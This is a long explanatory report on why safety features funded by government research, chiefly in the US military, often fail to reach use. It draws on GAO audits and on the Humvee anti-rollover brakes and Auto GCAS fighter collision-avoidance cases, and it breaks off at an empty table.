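# Why safety features built for one customer often go unadopted

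## How a safety feature gets from a research contract into use

A safeguard is a feature, test or restriction meant to prevent harm from a product. Governments and other large customers pay for a good deal of research into safeguards, and quite often they receive a working version but never buy it. In the 1970s, for instance, the US government paid Minicars, a small Californian firm, for a research car that would protect its occupants in severe crashes, but no carmaker put it on sale. After a research project is finished, different offices with separate budgets must each make decisions before the safeguard reaches daily use, and any of those decisions can stop it.

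The American armed forces are an unusually well-documented example because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed their technology projects for decades.

### The path

The table gives the usual order for a piece of American military equipment. Real projects skip steps or take two at once.

| Step | Who decides | Who pays | Document |
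|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | A research office, such as the Office of Naval Research | The research budget | Research contract or agreement |
| Prototype (a working version that shows something can be done) | The research office, ideally together with a likely buyer | Either office, or both | Prototype agreement, sometimes with a transition agreement |
| Test | The manager of the programme that might use it, on the testers' evidence | Usually the purchasing side | Test report or readiness assessment |
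| Requirement | The military service that will own the equipment | No new money at this step | Requirement document |
| Purchase | The programme manager, within a budget that Congress approves | The service | Production contract |
| Installation | The programme office, with a factory or depot | The service | Modification work order, for equipment already in service |
| Daily use | Commanders and operators | The unit, in time, training and upkeep | Operating instructions, plus a signed risk acceptance for any known hazard that remains |

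A brake system for the Humvee, the Army's light utility truck, went from a research contract into use. Humvees, especially armoured ones, had a long record of rolling over. To address this, the system combined anti-lock brakes with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to slide. *Army outfits first vehicles with electronic stability control* (Parsons, 2015) reported that the Army already had stability control on a mine-resistant truck. By 2018 the firm Ricardo had fitted its system to ten Humvees of the Michigan National Guard, in coordination with the Office of Naval Research, and a company vice president said it was ready, according to DSIAC, a Pentagon information service.

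Assurance is evidence that a safeguard works as stated, and a seller's word does not provide it. But the Army acted in the same year, setting a requirement that all new or rebuilt Humvees have the system, according to *House panel wants faster adoption of humvee anti-rollover tech* (Sterenfeld, 2021). A requirement is a written condition that a product must meet before the buyer will accept it. Congress had pressed for rollover measures in its 2018 defence act, according to *Innovative Advanced Braking and Suspension Systems Save Soldier's Lives*, an article from NCMS, a manufacturing research group.

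That requirement did not cover trucks already on the road, so the Army had to buy kits for them. In March 2021 it signed a contract for up to 9,480 kits over three years (Army Recognition, *Ricardo Defense to deliver ABS/ESC retrofit kits for US Army Humvees*, 2021). A House subcommittee complained that summer that the work was going too slowly. In August 2023 the Army added $385.6 million to an initial $89.8 million (Thropp, *Ricardo Defense awarded 386m Army contract modification for Humvee safety tech retrofit*, 2023). Four months later a depot in Texas installed the 10,000th kit (U.S. Army, *Army hits milestone*). Ricardo had adapted commercial technology for the kits, so little of the five years after 2018 can have been spent on invention, and most of it presumably went to budgets, contracts and depot time.

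Budgeting alone can delay a willing buyer. A military office has to propose a project in its multi-year spending plan before Congress can fund it, and GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) puts the wait at almost two years. The gap between a finished prototype and the money and orders for production is commonly called the "valley of death". A safeguard has normally got past this gap once it has a place in a program of record, a defence purchase with its own approved line in the multi-year budget. Since fiscal year 2022 the Pentagon has also run a fund that pays smaller defence suppliers to start production before regular budget funding arrives.

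The Pentagon began changing how it sets requirements in November 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes the older arrangement as three linked systems for identifying military needs, budgeting for them and buying the equipment. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025) began to dismantle the joint system for requirements and left each service to determine its own, with narrow exceptions. It also ordered a new reserve of money, beginning with the 2027 budget, to help joint projects move from research into procurement. A safeguard that every service could use will now, in most cases, need each service's separate agreement.

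Transition is the handover of a technology from research to a programme or product that will put it into use. Pentagon offices count transitions differently. The research and engineering office counts one when a prototype passes to a military department's program of record, and by that measure 42 of 50 projects in its prototyping programmes succeeded in fiscal year 2023. The Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the forces, counts production awards. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) reports that 62 of the 450 prototype agreements the unit awarded between 2016 and 2023 led to production, which amounts to about half of the projects with at least one completed prototype. Neither rate measures how many people used the product.

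### Sponsor, buyer, user and the person harmed

The sponsor is the office that pays for research or a prototype. The buyer is the office that purchases the product people will use. These are often different offices, even within the same agency.

The people who fund, buy, use and most need a safety feature can all be different. In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry's research office pays a university team to build a sensor that stops a fuel truck when someone is standing behind it. The sponsor is the research director, whose job is done when the demonstration succeeds. The buyer is the manager of the truck programme, who has a fixed budget for a fixed number of trucks and would have to buy fewer to pay for sensors. The user is the driver, who must put up with a truck that sometimes stops for a traffic cone. The person harmed is a cleaner who crosses the yard at night and would gain most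 from the sensor. The cleaner works for a contractor, has never heard of the sensor and has no part in the decisions about it.

In real projects the roles often overlap, and the overlap seems to help. Partner organisations supplied more than 90 percent of the money for the Defense Innovation Unit's prototypes. In one project on cyber threats, US Cyber Command was ready to pay for both the prototypes and the work that followed, and three of the four prototypes went on to production awards. This was only one of six projects that GAO picked for review, so it illustrates the benefit of overlap but doesn't prove it.

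American defence policy also makes a named official answer for any remaining hazard. Slides hosted by NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, set out the rule as it then stood. Before exposing people to a known hazard, the programme manager must document that an official of the right rank has accepted the risk. The manager can accept medium and low risks, but serious ones go to the executive above and high ones to the service's top acquisition official. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree, according to further NDIA slides. This gives drivers a say, but it may not give cleaners one.

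### Four outcomes that people call non-adoption

Even if the fuel-truck sensor works, the ministry may never buy it. Officials told GAO about several cases in which commanders in the field had asked for a technology that was ready, but no military department had budgeted for it. From outside, a delayed purchase can look like one that will never happen. The Navy had two successful prototypes of a small underwater vehicle in 2019. One got a production contract in 2023, when the other still had none.

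One base commander may order sensors for the local yard while other bases do not. Similarly, for years some Humvees had the new brakes and others of the same model did not. In 2018, it would have been accurate to report that "the Army has adopted" the system, but that would not have helped a soldier whose older vehicle lacked it.

A third possibility is that every truck has the sensor but drivers switch it off, or that an official signs a waiver, which is permission to buy or use a product that does not meet a requirement. Purchase records will not show whether a sensor has been switched off. Car regulation has had similar problems. A federal standard that took effect in August 1973 called for an interlock between seat belts and ignition, but drivers and legislators resented it so much that Congress repealed the rule in 1974 (Rothberg 1976, *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program*).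 In 1972, Congress had also let the government exempt carmakers that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year from a safety standard if compliance would cause them substantial economic hardship.

Finally, the army may fit the sensor to its whole fleet while no civilian fuel company ever adopts it. The army's records would then show complete success, even though cleaners in civilian yards would be as exposed as before.

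These outcomes need different remedies. More research money does not help when drivers have turned a sensor off, and a stricter army requirement does not directly affect a civilian depot.

### What a buyer commits itself to

A large customer that wants a safeguard can pay for research, require the safeguard in its own purchases, or support a mandate. A mandate is a rule that applies to every seller or every purchase, regardless of what any one buyer wants.

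Paying for research commits the Pentagon to very little. Much American defence prototyping runs on "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from the usual procurement rules. When a prototype from a competitively awarded agreement succeeds, the Pentagon may order production from the same firm without a new competition, but it doesn't have to. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports over $16 billion in prototype agreements for fiscal year 2024 and $2 billion in production agreements of the same type. The gap between these figures overstates the failure rate by an unknown amount. Many projects switch to standard contracts for production, as ten of the 18 weapon systems in the audit planned to do, and the Pentagon does not systematically track which of those contracts grew out of prototypes.

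Requiring a safeguard costs the buyer much more than funding research on it. The buyer must pay for the safeguard on every unit, check that it is there and works, and either reject products that lack it or sign waivers. What a requirement covers depends on its wording, as the owners of older Humvees found, and it doesn't bind other customers.

A mandate spreads the cost across all purchasers, but the original customer gives up control over what is required and when. Someone also has to define the safeguard in terms an inspector can measure on any maker's product. When Congress created federal car safety standards in 1966, it wanted regulators to set the performance required of a braking system and leave the design to the manufacturer. Rothberg quotes a comparison from the time to building codes, which specify the load a wall must carry and let the builder choose the materials. A mandate also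 needs lasting political support, and the requirement for seat-belt interlocks lasted only about a year.

### When not buying is the right decision

A buyer may be right to turn down a safety feature that is immature, too expensive, or less effective than an alternative.

The evidence that immature technology causes problems is fairly strong. In GAO's *Best Practices* (2006), which sampled 52 weapon programmes, development costs grew by an average of 4.8 percent over the first full estimate where the technology was mature at the start, and by about 35 percent where it was not. Some of that difference may reflect ambition, since programmes that use untried technology are probably harder in other ways too. The Army committed early to an augmented-reality headset, signing a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, then ran into hardware and software faults and cut the programme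 back. Programmes have continued to start this way. Of 40 that entered a rapid-prototyping route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, according to SimIS's summary of a GAO audit (2026).

Private companies routinely turn down technology from their own laboratories. The 2006 audit looked at how Boeing, IBM, Motorola and 3M moved technology into products. 3M officials named costly manufacturing as a major reason for a product manager to decline a technology. Motorola and 3M both wanted a product line's commitment before a project went far, and without one they ended the project or required other proof of its value. The companies' transition agreements listed the cost, schedule and performance that the laboratory had to demonstrate. If the laboratory missed them, the product line could drop the technology and choose another. A research office would probably be attempting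 too little if all its prototypes went into production. Officials at the Defense Innovation Unit told GAO that a transition rate of roughly half reflected a reasonable amount of risk.

A buyer's refusal of a safeguard proves little by itself. Each case depends on whether the feature worked in the buyer's own product under realistic conditions, what it cost per unit, including upkeep and false alarms, and whether something cheaper could have prevented the same harm. A fence and a marked walkway might protect the cleaner in the truck yard as well as the sensor would, in which case the programme manager was right to refuse the sensor.

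## Why the agency that funds a prototype often does not buy it

In the American defence system, a research office can finish a working safeguard when nobody on the purchasing side has the money, the instructions or a reason to buy it. Congress funds research and purchasing separately, and the services plan their spending about two years ahead. Another office writes the requirement, and the purchasing manager is accountable for cost, schedule and performance. A safeguard missing from the requirement is at a disadvantage at each of these steps, even when everyone agrees that it works.

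### Money, timing and the requirement

The Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation has seven categories, which run roughly in sequence from basic research to operational systems, according to GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013). Research offices control the first three: basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. The fourth pays for testing prototypes in realistic conditions, and the rest support developing particular products. A separate procurement budget pays for finished equipment. In fiscal year 2006, the research offices had about $13 billion and product development had about $58 billion.

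New prototypes tend to get stuck at the fourth category of funding. Either research or acquisition offices could do the work it pays for, but by custom the acquisition offices do it, so a research office runs short of the right kind of money just as a buyer starts asking for more proof. In 2006 GAO recommended giving research offices a share of this funding so that they could manage the handover themselves. The Pentagon refused, arguing that acquisition programmes have the training to field equipment and are responsible for a stable design, a reliable contractor and long-term support. That is a reasonable argument for having acquisition programmes run the final stages, but the refusal leaves the research office dependent on a buyer who may have other plans for the money.

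The budget calendar also makes it hard to buy a prototype soon after it is finished. To have purchase money ready when a two-year research project ends, a manager has to request it at about the time the project begins, before there are any test results. If the manager waits for the results, the finished prototype may sit unused for two years. The Navy, for example, had an interested user for a filter that removes interference from certain military radios. Officials could not get money for it in the 2015 or 2016 budget and applied again for 2017, according to GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015).

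The services usually settle their requirements earlier still. GAO director Oakley told Congress in *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) that programmes in the traditional process fix their cost, schedule and performance targets before design work starts and before anyone has tested the critical technologies. If the fuel-truck sensor first works in the fourth year of a truck programme, the requirement it has to fit is already more than four years old. The laboratory that built the sensor has no authority to reopen that requirement, so someone would have to persuade the service to do it.

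The programme manager has little reason to push for the sensor. Suppose the programme has $200 million for 1,000 trucks and the sensor would add $4,000 to the price of each. The same budget would then buy only 980 trucks. If the requirement calls for 1,000 trucks and does not cover the danger to people standing behind them, the manager can meet every target only by leaving the sensor out. An official of the right rank can also deal with the hazard more cheaply, by signing a formal acceptance of the risk.

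Incentives higher up have the same effect. In 2006 GAO described fierce competition among the services for money to start new programmes, in which technologies promoted with superlatives about "speed and lethality" got more attention than others. Contractors, too, respond to what the Pentagon pays for. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon paid contractors on the F-35 fighter hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, though the terms let the contractor earn part of the fee on an aircraft up to 60 days late. A service can still write a safeguard into a requirement, as the Army did with the Humvee's brakes, but only if someone with the authority to do so wants it.

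Even a programme office that wants a laboratory's technology may not control whether it is used. Air Force and Army officials told GAO that prime contractors, the firms with overall responsibility for a weapon, sometimes used their own technology instead of a government laboratory's, even though the laboratory had met the agreed targets. The laboratory and the programme office usually sign their agreement before the Pentagon has picked the contractor, so the contractor has made no commitment to use the laboratory's technology.

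### How many prototypes get through

Published success rates vary widely, mainly because offices stop counting at different points. The widest review of a single agency is GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), which covers DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA also funds work on AI safety. The table compares the review's count with GAO's other counts.

| Review | Projects | What counted as success | Result |
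|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | Navy projects due to transition in fiscal year 2005 | Transition as planned | About two-thirds |
| GAO, 2013 | Projects in programmes set up to help transition | Each programme's own definition | 56 to 86 percent, self-reported |
| GAO, 2013 | 155 products that one Navy programme handed over in 2006–2011 | Use by the fleet | 21 percent in use, 35 percent pending, 44 percent failed |
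| GAO, 2015 | 44 completed Rapid Innovation projects | Arrival at a purchasing programme, military user, prime contractor or the market | 50 percent |
| GAO, 2015 | 150 DARPA programmes completed in 2010–2014 | Inconsistent definitions | No reliable rate |
| GAO, 2025 | 450 Defense Innovation Unit prototype agreements, 2016–2023 | Production award | 62 agreements |

The success rate of Future Naval Capabilities, the Navy's largest transition programme, depends heavily on when success is measured. The programme reported that 86 percent of its projects transitioned, the highest rate in the 2013 review. But when the Navy followed 155 of the programme's products past the handover, only about one in five had reached the fleet. Excluding those still waiting, about a third of the products with a known outcome went into use. The transition and fleet figures may cover different years, so the gap between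 them is inexact, but it is probably too large for the dates to explain. The Navy's review board attributed failures to obstacles such as users losing interest or a shortage of money.

The Navy was unusual in having checked, since most of the 20 programmes that GAO reviewed stopped following a project when their own funding ended, or soon after. Nearly a quarter of the 545 transitions the programmes reported for 2010 to 2012 were handovers to bodies such as test centres, other research organisations and industry, rather than to a purchasing programme or to troops. One Navy programme for high-risk ideas counted a project as a success if it showed that a technology was feasible and another research office took the technology further.

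These programmes also had advantages that ordinary research projects lack, so ordinary projects probably do worse. The programmes spent about $7.9 billion over three years, largely to move technology to users, and most chose technology that was already fairly mature. In several, the future user paid part of the cost.

A production order does not guarantee use either. According to GAO, the Army received nearly 10,000 of the first two versions of its augmented-reality headset and will store them because they do not meet soldiers' needs. Few offices count how many units of a safeguard are in use, though only that count comes close to measuring protection.

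### Why working prototypes found no buyer

Congress created the Rapid Innovation Program in its 2011 defence act to get promising technology, mostly from small firms, into weapon programmes. A project could normally receive up to $3 million over two years. GAO looked at 52 early projects. Of the 44 that had finished, half had transitioned. The most common obstacle for the other 22 was the lack of a committed user, which stopped 12 projects that had demonstrated their technology as planned. Six others had failed to meet requirements or to beat existing equipment, and four needed more development or testing.

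The Pentagon reviewed all 175 projects from the first round of funding. In October 2014 it expected 85 percent of them to meet at least four-fifths of their technical goals, but only half had a user who had committed future money.

Every project that GAO reviewed had named a purchasing programme or other possible user at the start, but this evidently involved little commitment. In several cases the services moved the expected money to higher priorities or cancelled the requirement while the project was still running. Other projects lost their purpose as the missions in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down.

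It seems to help if the people who buy also choose the research topic. The Navy and the Air Force had largely asked their acquisition offices what they needed, and 15 of their 25 completed projects transitioned. The Army had relied mainly on its research community, and 3 of its 10 did. An Army official said this reliance partly explained the service's shortage of funding commitments. The numbers are small, and the Navy and Air Force also gave their projects more support, so the choice of topics may account for only part of the difference.

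Written agreements do not ensure that a technology is adopted. In 2006 the Navy had them for 90 of the 115 projects it had marked for transition, a much higher share than in the other services combined. Yet about a third of the Navy projects due in fiscal year 2005 did not make the transition. A Navy official told GAO that these transitions failed because the technology cost more than the agreement allowed, the weapon's requirements had changed, the programme office had not budgeted for the technology, or the office considered it too risky compared with hardware already in production.

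The four companies that GAO visited for the same audit did more to ensure that their agreements were carried out. Motorola had liaison managers in its laboratories and product lines, and it tied their appraisals and pay rises to successful handovers. The companies expected almost every technology that reached the final stages to go into a product. If fewer did, managers examined their process or asked why nobody had ended the project earlier. The comparison is limited because GAO chose companies it already regarded as leaders and did not check whether less successful firms worked the same way. The incentives also differ, because a military service keeps its customers even if it delivers a wanted feature late, while a company loses sales.

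GAO could not calculate a reliable transition rate for DARPA because DARPA defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently. Instead, it examined a random sample of ten programmes to find what had helped them transition. The most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a programme began, while two other factors emerged only during the work. Ten cases can only suggest a pattern, but the importance of early demand fits the experience of the Rapid Innovation Program. It also puts many safeguards at a disadvantage, because the people they would protect are often not the buyers.

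DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, leaving it to programme managers and giving them little training in it. GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training and wider release of technical data. The Pentagon declined, and GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

### Research written to one customer's specification

GAO's counts cannot show whether a research award caused a later purchase, because a firm that won an award might have sold to the Pentagon without it. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) got closer to an answer in *Opening Up Military Innovation* by comparing firms that narrowly won Air Force research awards with firms that narrowly lost them.

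The awards came from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, for which large federal agencies must set aside a fixed share of their outside research budgets. In a "conventional" competition, the Air Force specifies the technology it wants. In an "open" competition, which it introduced in 2018, firms can propose anything they think the Air Force might need. The Air Force ran both kinds at the same time. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the data covered 21,365 proposals that 6,701 firms submitted from 2003 to 2019, and the researchers followed outcomes until early 2023.

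The method, a regression discontinuity design, uses the scores that evaluators gave each proposal. Firms that scored just above the cutoff for an award should closely resemble firms that scored just below it, except that they won. If the two groups' later results differ sharply, the award is the likely cause.

According to a 2022 brief from the Cato Institute, winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract from outside the small-business programme by 7.5 percentage points. That was 51 percent of the average among applicants to open topics, which implies an average of about 15 percent. An open award also raised the chance of later venture capital investment by 5.4 points, from an average of about 8 percent, while conventional awards had no significant effect on it. The 2025 article also found that conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but that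 they made firms more likely to win further awards from the same research programme, which the researchers call lock-in.

Open competitions attracted more newcomers, so part of the contrast could come from the firms rather than the format. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Van Reenen, Howell and Rathje, 2021), an earlier version of the study, offers some evidence against this. It found that winning a conventional competition also increased innovation when the topic was less specific.

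Building to one customer's narrow specification can be a poor way for a developer to reach a wider market. The firm may finish with a prototype that suits only the office that described it. If that office does not buy, the easiest next source of income may be another research award. This is a plausible interpretation, but the researchers tracked each firm's later contracts, which might have been for something other than the prototype. Their estimates also apply most directly to firms near the cutoff.

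These results seem to conflict with GAO's evidence that projects do better when the military has asked for them. The need for a buyer with money could explain both findings. A detailed topic description does not prove that such a buyer exists, because a research office can specify a sensor in detail even if no truck programme has agreed to fit it. Neither body of evidence tests this explanation directly.

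Open research topics would not necessarily produce more safeguards. A firm that can propose anything will tend to propose what it expects to sell, and the fuel-truck sensor has no obvious customer. The study also does not support vagueness in purchase requirements, which, unlike research topics, commit a buyer to pay. A safeguard has the worst prospects when the research contract specifies it tightly and the purchase requirement leaves it out.

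### Whether a low rate is a sign of healthy research

Research offices can respond to some of these figures by saying that ambitious work involves failures, as Defense Innovation Unit officials did. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that DARPA's stated purpose is to show "what is possible" rather than to refine and deliver equipment. Some projects are also useful without leading to a purchase. One Army project under the Rapid Innovation Program built a prototype field kitchen, and the Army planned to use the results when writing requirements for a later programme.

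This defence covers projects that fail because the technology does not work, or that set out only to learn something. It does not fit most of the 12 Rapid Innovation projects that worked but found no user, even though some may have transitioned later and officials said that some had been valuable anyway. The programme was meant to get technology into use quickly, and the projects' technical risk had largely been settled by the time they stalled.

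The 150 DARPA programmes pose a similar problem. GAO reviewed only programmes that had been completed successfully, so a low rate of use among them, if anyone could measure it, would have little to do with DARPA's willingness to take technical risks and more to do with whether anyone had been waiting for the results.

When and why projects stop is a better test than the overall adoption rate. A research office should find out early if a sensor cannot tell a person from a traffic cone, and end the work. But when a sensor passes every trial and then stalls because nobody has requested a budget line for it, the office learns nothing about sensors from the failure.

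### The lack of separate figures for safety

None of these studies separates safety features from other technology. GAO grouped projects by programme, military service, recipient and maturity, while Howell and colleagues grouped awards by type of topic. The project lists in the 2013 review include protective items, such as seats designed around the occupants of Army vehicles, sensors that record blasts so medics can assess head injuries, and faster blood-type tests to make transfusions safer. But GAO gives success rates only for whole programmes, so nobody can tell whether protective items did better or worse than the rest.

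The claim that safeguards are harder to get adopted than other features therefore rests on the incentives described above and on individual cases. For example, the automatic system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground took thirty years to get from its first test to the fleet. The incentives give good reason to expect a difference, but its size is unknown.

Protective equipment can also reach troops quickly. When American convoys in Iraq were coming under sniper fire without realising it, the Army made an urgent request for a way to detect shots. DARPA fielded an acoustic detector called Boomerang within 60 days, according to GAO. The first version held up poorly in the weather and wartime conditions, so DARPA's military liaison officers helped arrange training, spare parts and maintenance for the second.

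Safeguards can also be adopted because they save money. One $730,000 project sought stronger, more corrosion-resistant fasteners for submarines, because the Navy had to replace the existing ones periodically to prevent a catastrophic failure. Officials expected the new ones to save $1.1 million per submarine per year. The Marine Corps set up a purchasing programme for an improved wheel assembly for mine rollers, which set off buried explosives ahead of a vehicle. The new assembly worked at a greater range of speeds, and GAO reported that it was likely to cost less than the original. Officials or auditors chose to report these successes, so they don't show how often safeguards succeed. But each had either an urgent request from the field or a saving for the office that would pay, and the fuel-truck sensor has neither.

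### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government has begun to change several parts of this system. An executive order in April 2025 called for an overhaul of defence purchasing. In November the Pentagon announced an overhaul, began to dismantle the joint requirements system, and gave each military department 90 days to begin reviewing its own requirements process. The defence act for 2026 created "portfolio acquisition executives", who have authority over the plans, budgets and execution of a group of programmes and can change or end the development of a capability.

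Such an executive could help get a safeguard adopted. An official in charge of several truck programmes might pay once to adapt a sensor for all of them, while the manager of a single programme would see only an extra cost. That would depend on how much freedom the executive had to move money, and on whether superiors gave any credit for preventing accidents.

The stated priority of the reforms is speed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the most expensive programmes, found that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Even on the faster route for rapid prototyping, seven of the eight programmes GAO examined still had immature technologies. GAO recommended that rapid programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. That approach could favour a safeguard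 that has already passed its tests over a more glamorous feature that has not.

GAO also wants the Pentagon to copy companies that first release a "minimum viable product", with just enough capability for customers to see its value, and add the rest in later versions. A sensor that drivers find annoying is an obvious thing to leave out of the first version, but regular updates to a truck would give the service repeated chances to add it, while a programme that fixes its design for a decade may offer none. Much would depend on whether the service treated the safeguard as part of the minimum.

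In June 2026 GAO wrote that it was "too soon" to see tangible results from the new policies, and that the Pentagon had so far carried out almost none of the recommendations on iterative development that GAO had made since 2022. Oakley had told Congress a year earlier that arrangements such as the Defense Innovation Unit were largely workarounds for the main purchasing system.

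## Automatic ground collision avoidance: thirty years from first test to fighter fleet

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, took thirty years to get through the American purchasing system. It takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. Engineers began work on it in 1984, and the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014.

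The system is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. The Air Force estimated that these crashes caused 75 percent of F-16 deaths and 26 percent of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* (2014).

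### How the system works

The aircraft carries a digital map of ground heights. The navigation equipment locates the aircraft on the map, and a computer projects its path over the terrain ahead and compares that path with a profile of the ground. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes these steps, drawing partly on interviews with the system's engineers.

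Skoog (2009), the project's manager at NASA, gave more detail in the slides *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The computer builds the profile from the highest nearby map point in each distance band. The path it tests against this profile includes the escape: a short delay, a roll, a pull-up and a climb. As long as that path clears the ground, the pilot still has time and the system does nothing. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

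The test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, Skoog later said that overriding it in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, but let the pilot pull up harder or cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick. A disoriented pilot can also trigger a recovery by hand.

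### The 1.5-second limit

Fighters already had systems that warned of approaching ground, but these gave so many false alarms that some pilots turned them off. Warnings also could not help an unconscious pilot. An automatic system would solve that problem, but it could make false alarms worse by taking control of the aircraft when nothing was wrong.

In 1997, the team ran flight tests to find out how late a recovery had to start. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The team measured the margin in time. Earlier researchers had used height above the ground, but a height that is safe in a shallow descent can be fatal in a steep dive.

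The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and did not start too early. The earliest acceptable start was about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would still miss the ground. Errors in the map, navigation and predicted recovery had to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

The 1.5-second limit also ruled out a warning system that never annoyed pilots. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so any warning that leaves enough time comes too early to meet the limit. Niedober and colleagues concluded that only an automatic recovery could avoid the problem.

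The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The first means that the system should act only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they probably would if it kept interrupting low-level attack runs. The fuel-truck sensor that stops for traffic cones would fail the second requirement. The ranking seems to have reduced protection only slightly, since the designers still expected the system to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record.

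### Whether pilots would accept it

Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. Most at first trusted it less than its performance deserved, but their trust came closer to the right level with experience. On a ten-point scale of how much automation they would accept, 65 percent chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to the test pilots' trust.

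These pilots had helped develop the system, so they may have viewed it more favourably than ordinary squadron pilots did. Even so, some said it would benefit their colleagues but they did not need it themselves. The researchers also heard a rumour that the system did not work, which came from the crash of an aircraft that did not have it.

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 said it would change how they flew, and one reported already being more comfortable flying lower. The pilots disagreed about a display in which two arrowheads move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Pilots can use it to anticipate the recovery, but they could also use it to judge how much lower they can go. If the system leads pilots to take more risks, some of the crashes it prevents will be ones that were likely only because they had it.

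### From a test aircraft to a funded programme

The table follows the history in Niedober and colleagues. The F-35 date comes from Wetsig's Air Force Research Laboratory article, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Work starts on a research F-16, using a radar altimeter and covering only some flight conditions |
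| 1990–92 | Engineers add a digital terrain map |
| 1996 | Air Force money runs out, and the team seeks foreign partners; Sweden joins |
| 1997 | Flight tests establish the nuisance limit |
| 1998 | A system covering the full range of flight conditions flies |
| 2000–01 | The team demonstrates it to a Pentagon test office and Air Combat Command |
| May 2003 | The Secretary of Defense orders a 50 percent cut in accidents |
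| 2005–06 | The Defense Safety Oversight Council develops a business case |
| 2006–07 | The council invests $2.5 million to start a new programme |
| 2008–10 | The programme finishes the research and prepares the system for production |
| 2014 | The Air Force begins fielding it on F-16s |
| 2019 | Fielding begins on F-35s |

For most of its first 13 years, Auto GCAS was a sideline that supported other tests on the research F-16. In 1995 it saved that aircraft from a crash. From 1992 to 1997 the Auto GCAS team helped the Air Force Safety Center investigate F-16 crashes. The Air Force therefore had evidence of both the problem and a possible solution when its money for the work ran out.

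The first programme devoted to the system began in 1998, with Swedish help. Demonstrations in 2000 and 2001 did not lead promptly to production. Interviewees told Koltai and colleagues that combat systems often took priority over safety systems for funding. Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash, an attitude the researchers recorded as "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT stands for controlled flight into terrain).

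On 19 May 2003, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told the services to halve their accidents within two years. Elliott reported in *Rumsfeld* (2003) that 82 service members had died in aviation accidents in fiscal year 2002, 17 more than the year before, and that the number of aircraft destroyed had risen from 46 to 63. The order covered all accidents, on and off duty, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Announces Mishap Reduction Initiative* (2003). The Pentagon later raised the target to a 75 percent reduction, according to Torres and Smith in *DoD* (2007).

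The Defense Safety Oversight Council, headed by Under Secretary of Defense David Chu, led the effort. It collected accident figures from all the services and regularly showed senior leaders where they needed to improve. It also sponsored safeguards, including a device to warn Humvee drivers of a possible rollover.

The council's business case for Auto GCAS found that crashes into the ground had continued at the same rate despite many added warning systems, and that fighters could meet the accident target only with an automatic system. The second finding gave officials who had to meet the target a reason to pay for Auto GCAS. The listed author, Mapes, was a pilot and physician in the Secretary's office. Having a pilot as the author may have helped, since test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it.

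Supporters also argued that the system would improve combat strength, because an aircraft that crashes in training is unavailable for war. According to NLR, which cited FlightGlobal's *Savings in aircraft losses swing the argument in favour of auto-GCAS* (2013), the savings finally convinced the Pentagon.

The wider campaign to reduce accidents missed its original deadline for aviation. *Pentagon Efforts Target Preventable Accident Reduction* (Andrews, 2009) reports that the most serious aviation accidents fell by 45 percent between 2002 and 2009. Auto GCAS cannot have contributed to that fall, because no operational fighter had it yet.

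### Losses, projected savings and pilots saved

The Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths (Fabara, *Keeping the warfighter safe*, 2012). In 2009 Skoog counted seven preventable accidents and five deaths since the new programme began.

Officials made several projections of what the system would save:

| Source | Aircraft types | Lives | Aircraft | Money |
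|---|---|---|---|---|
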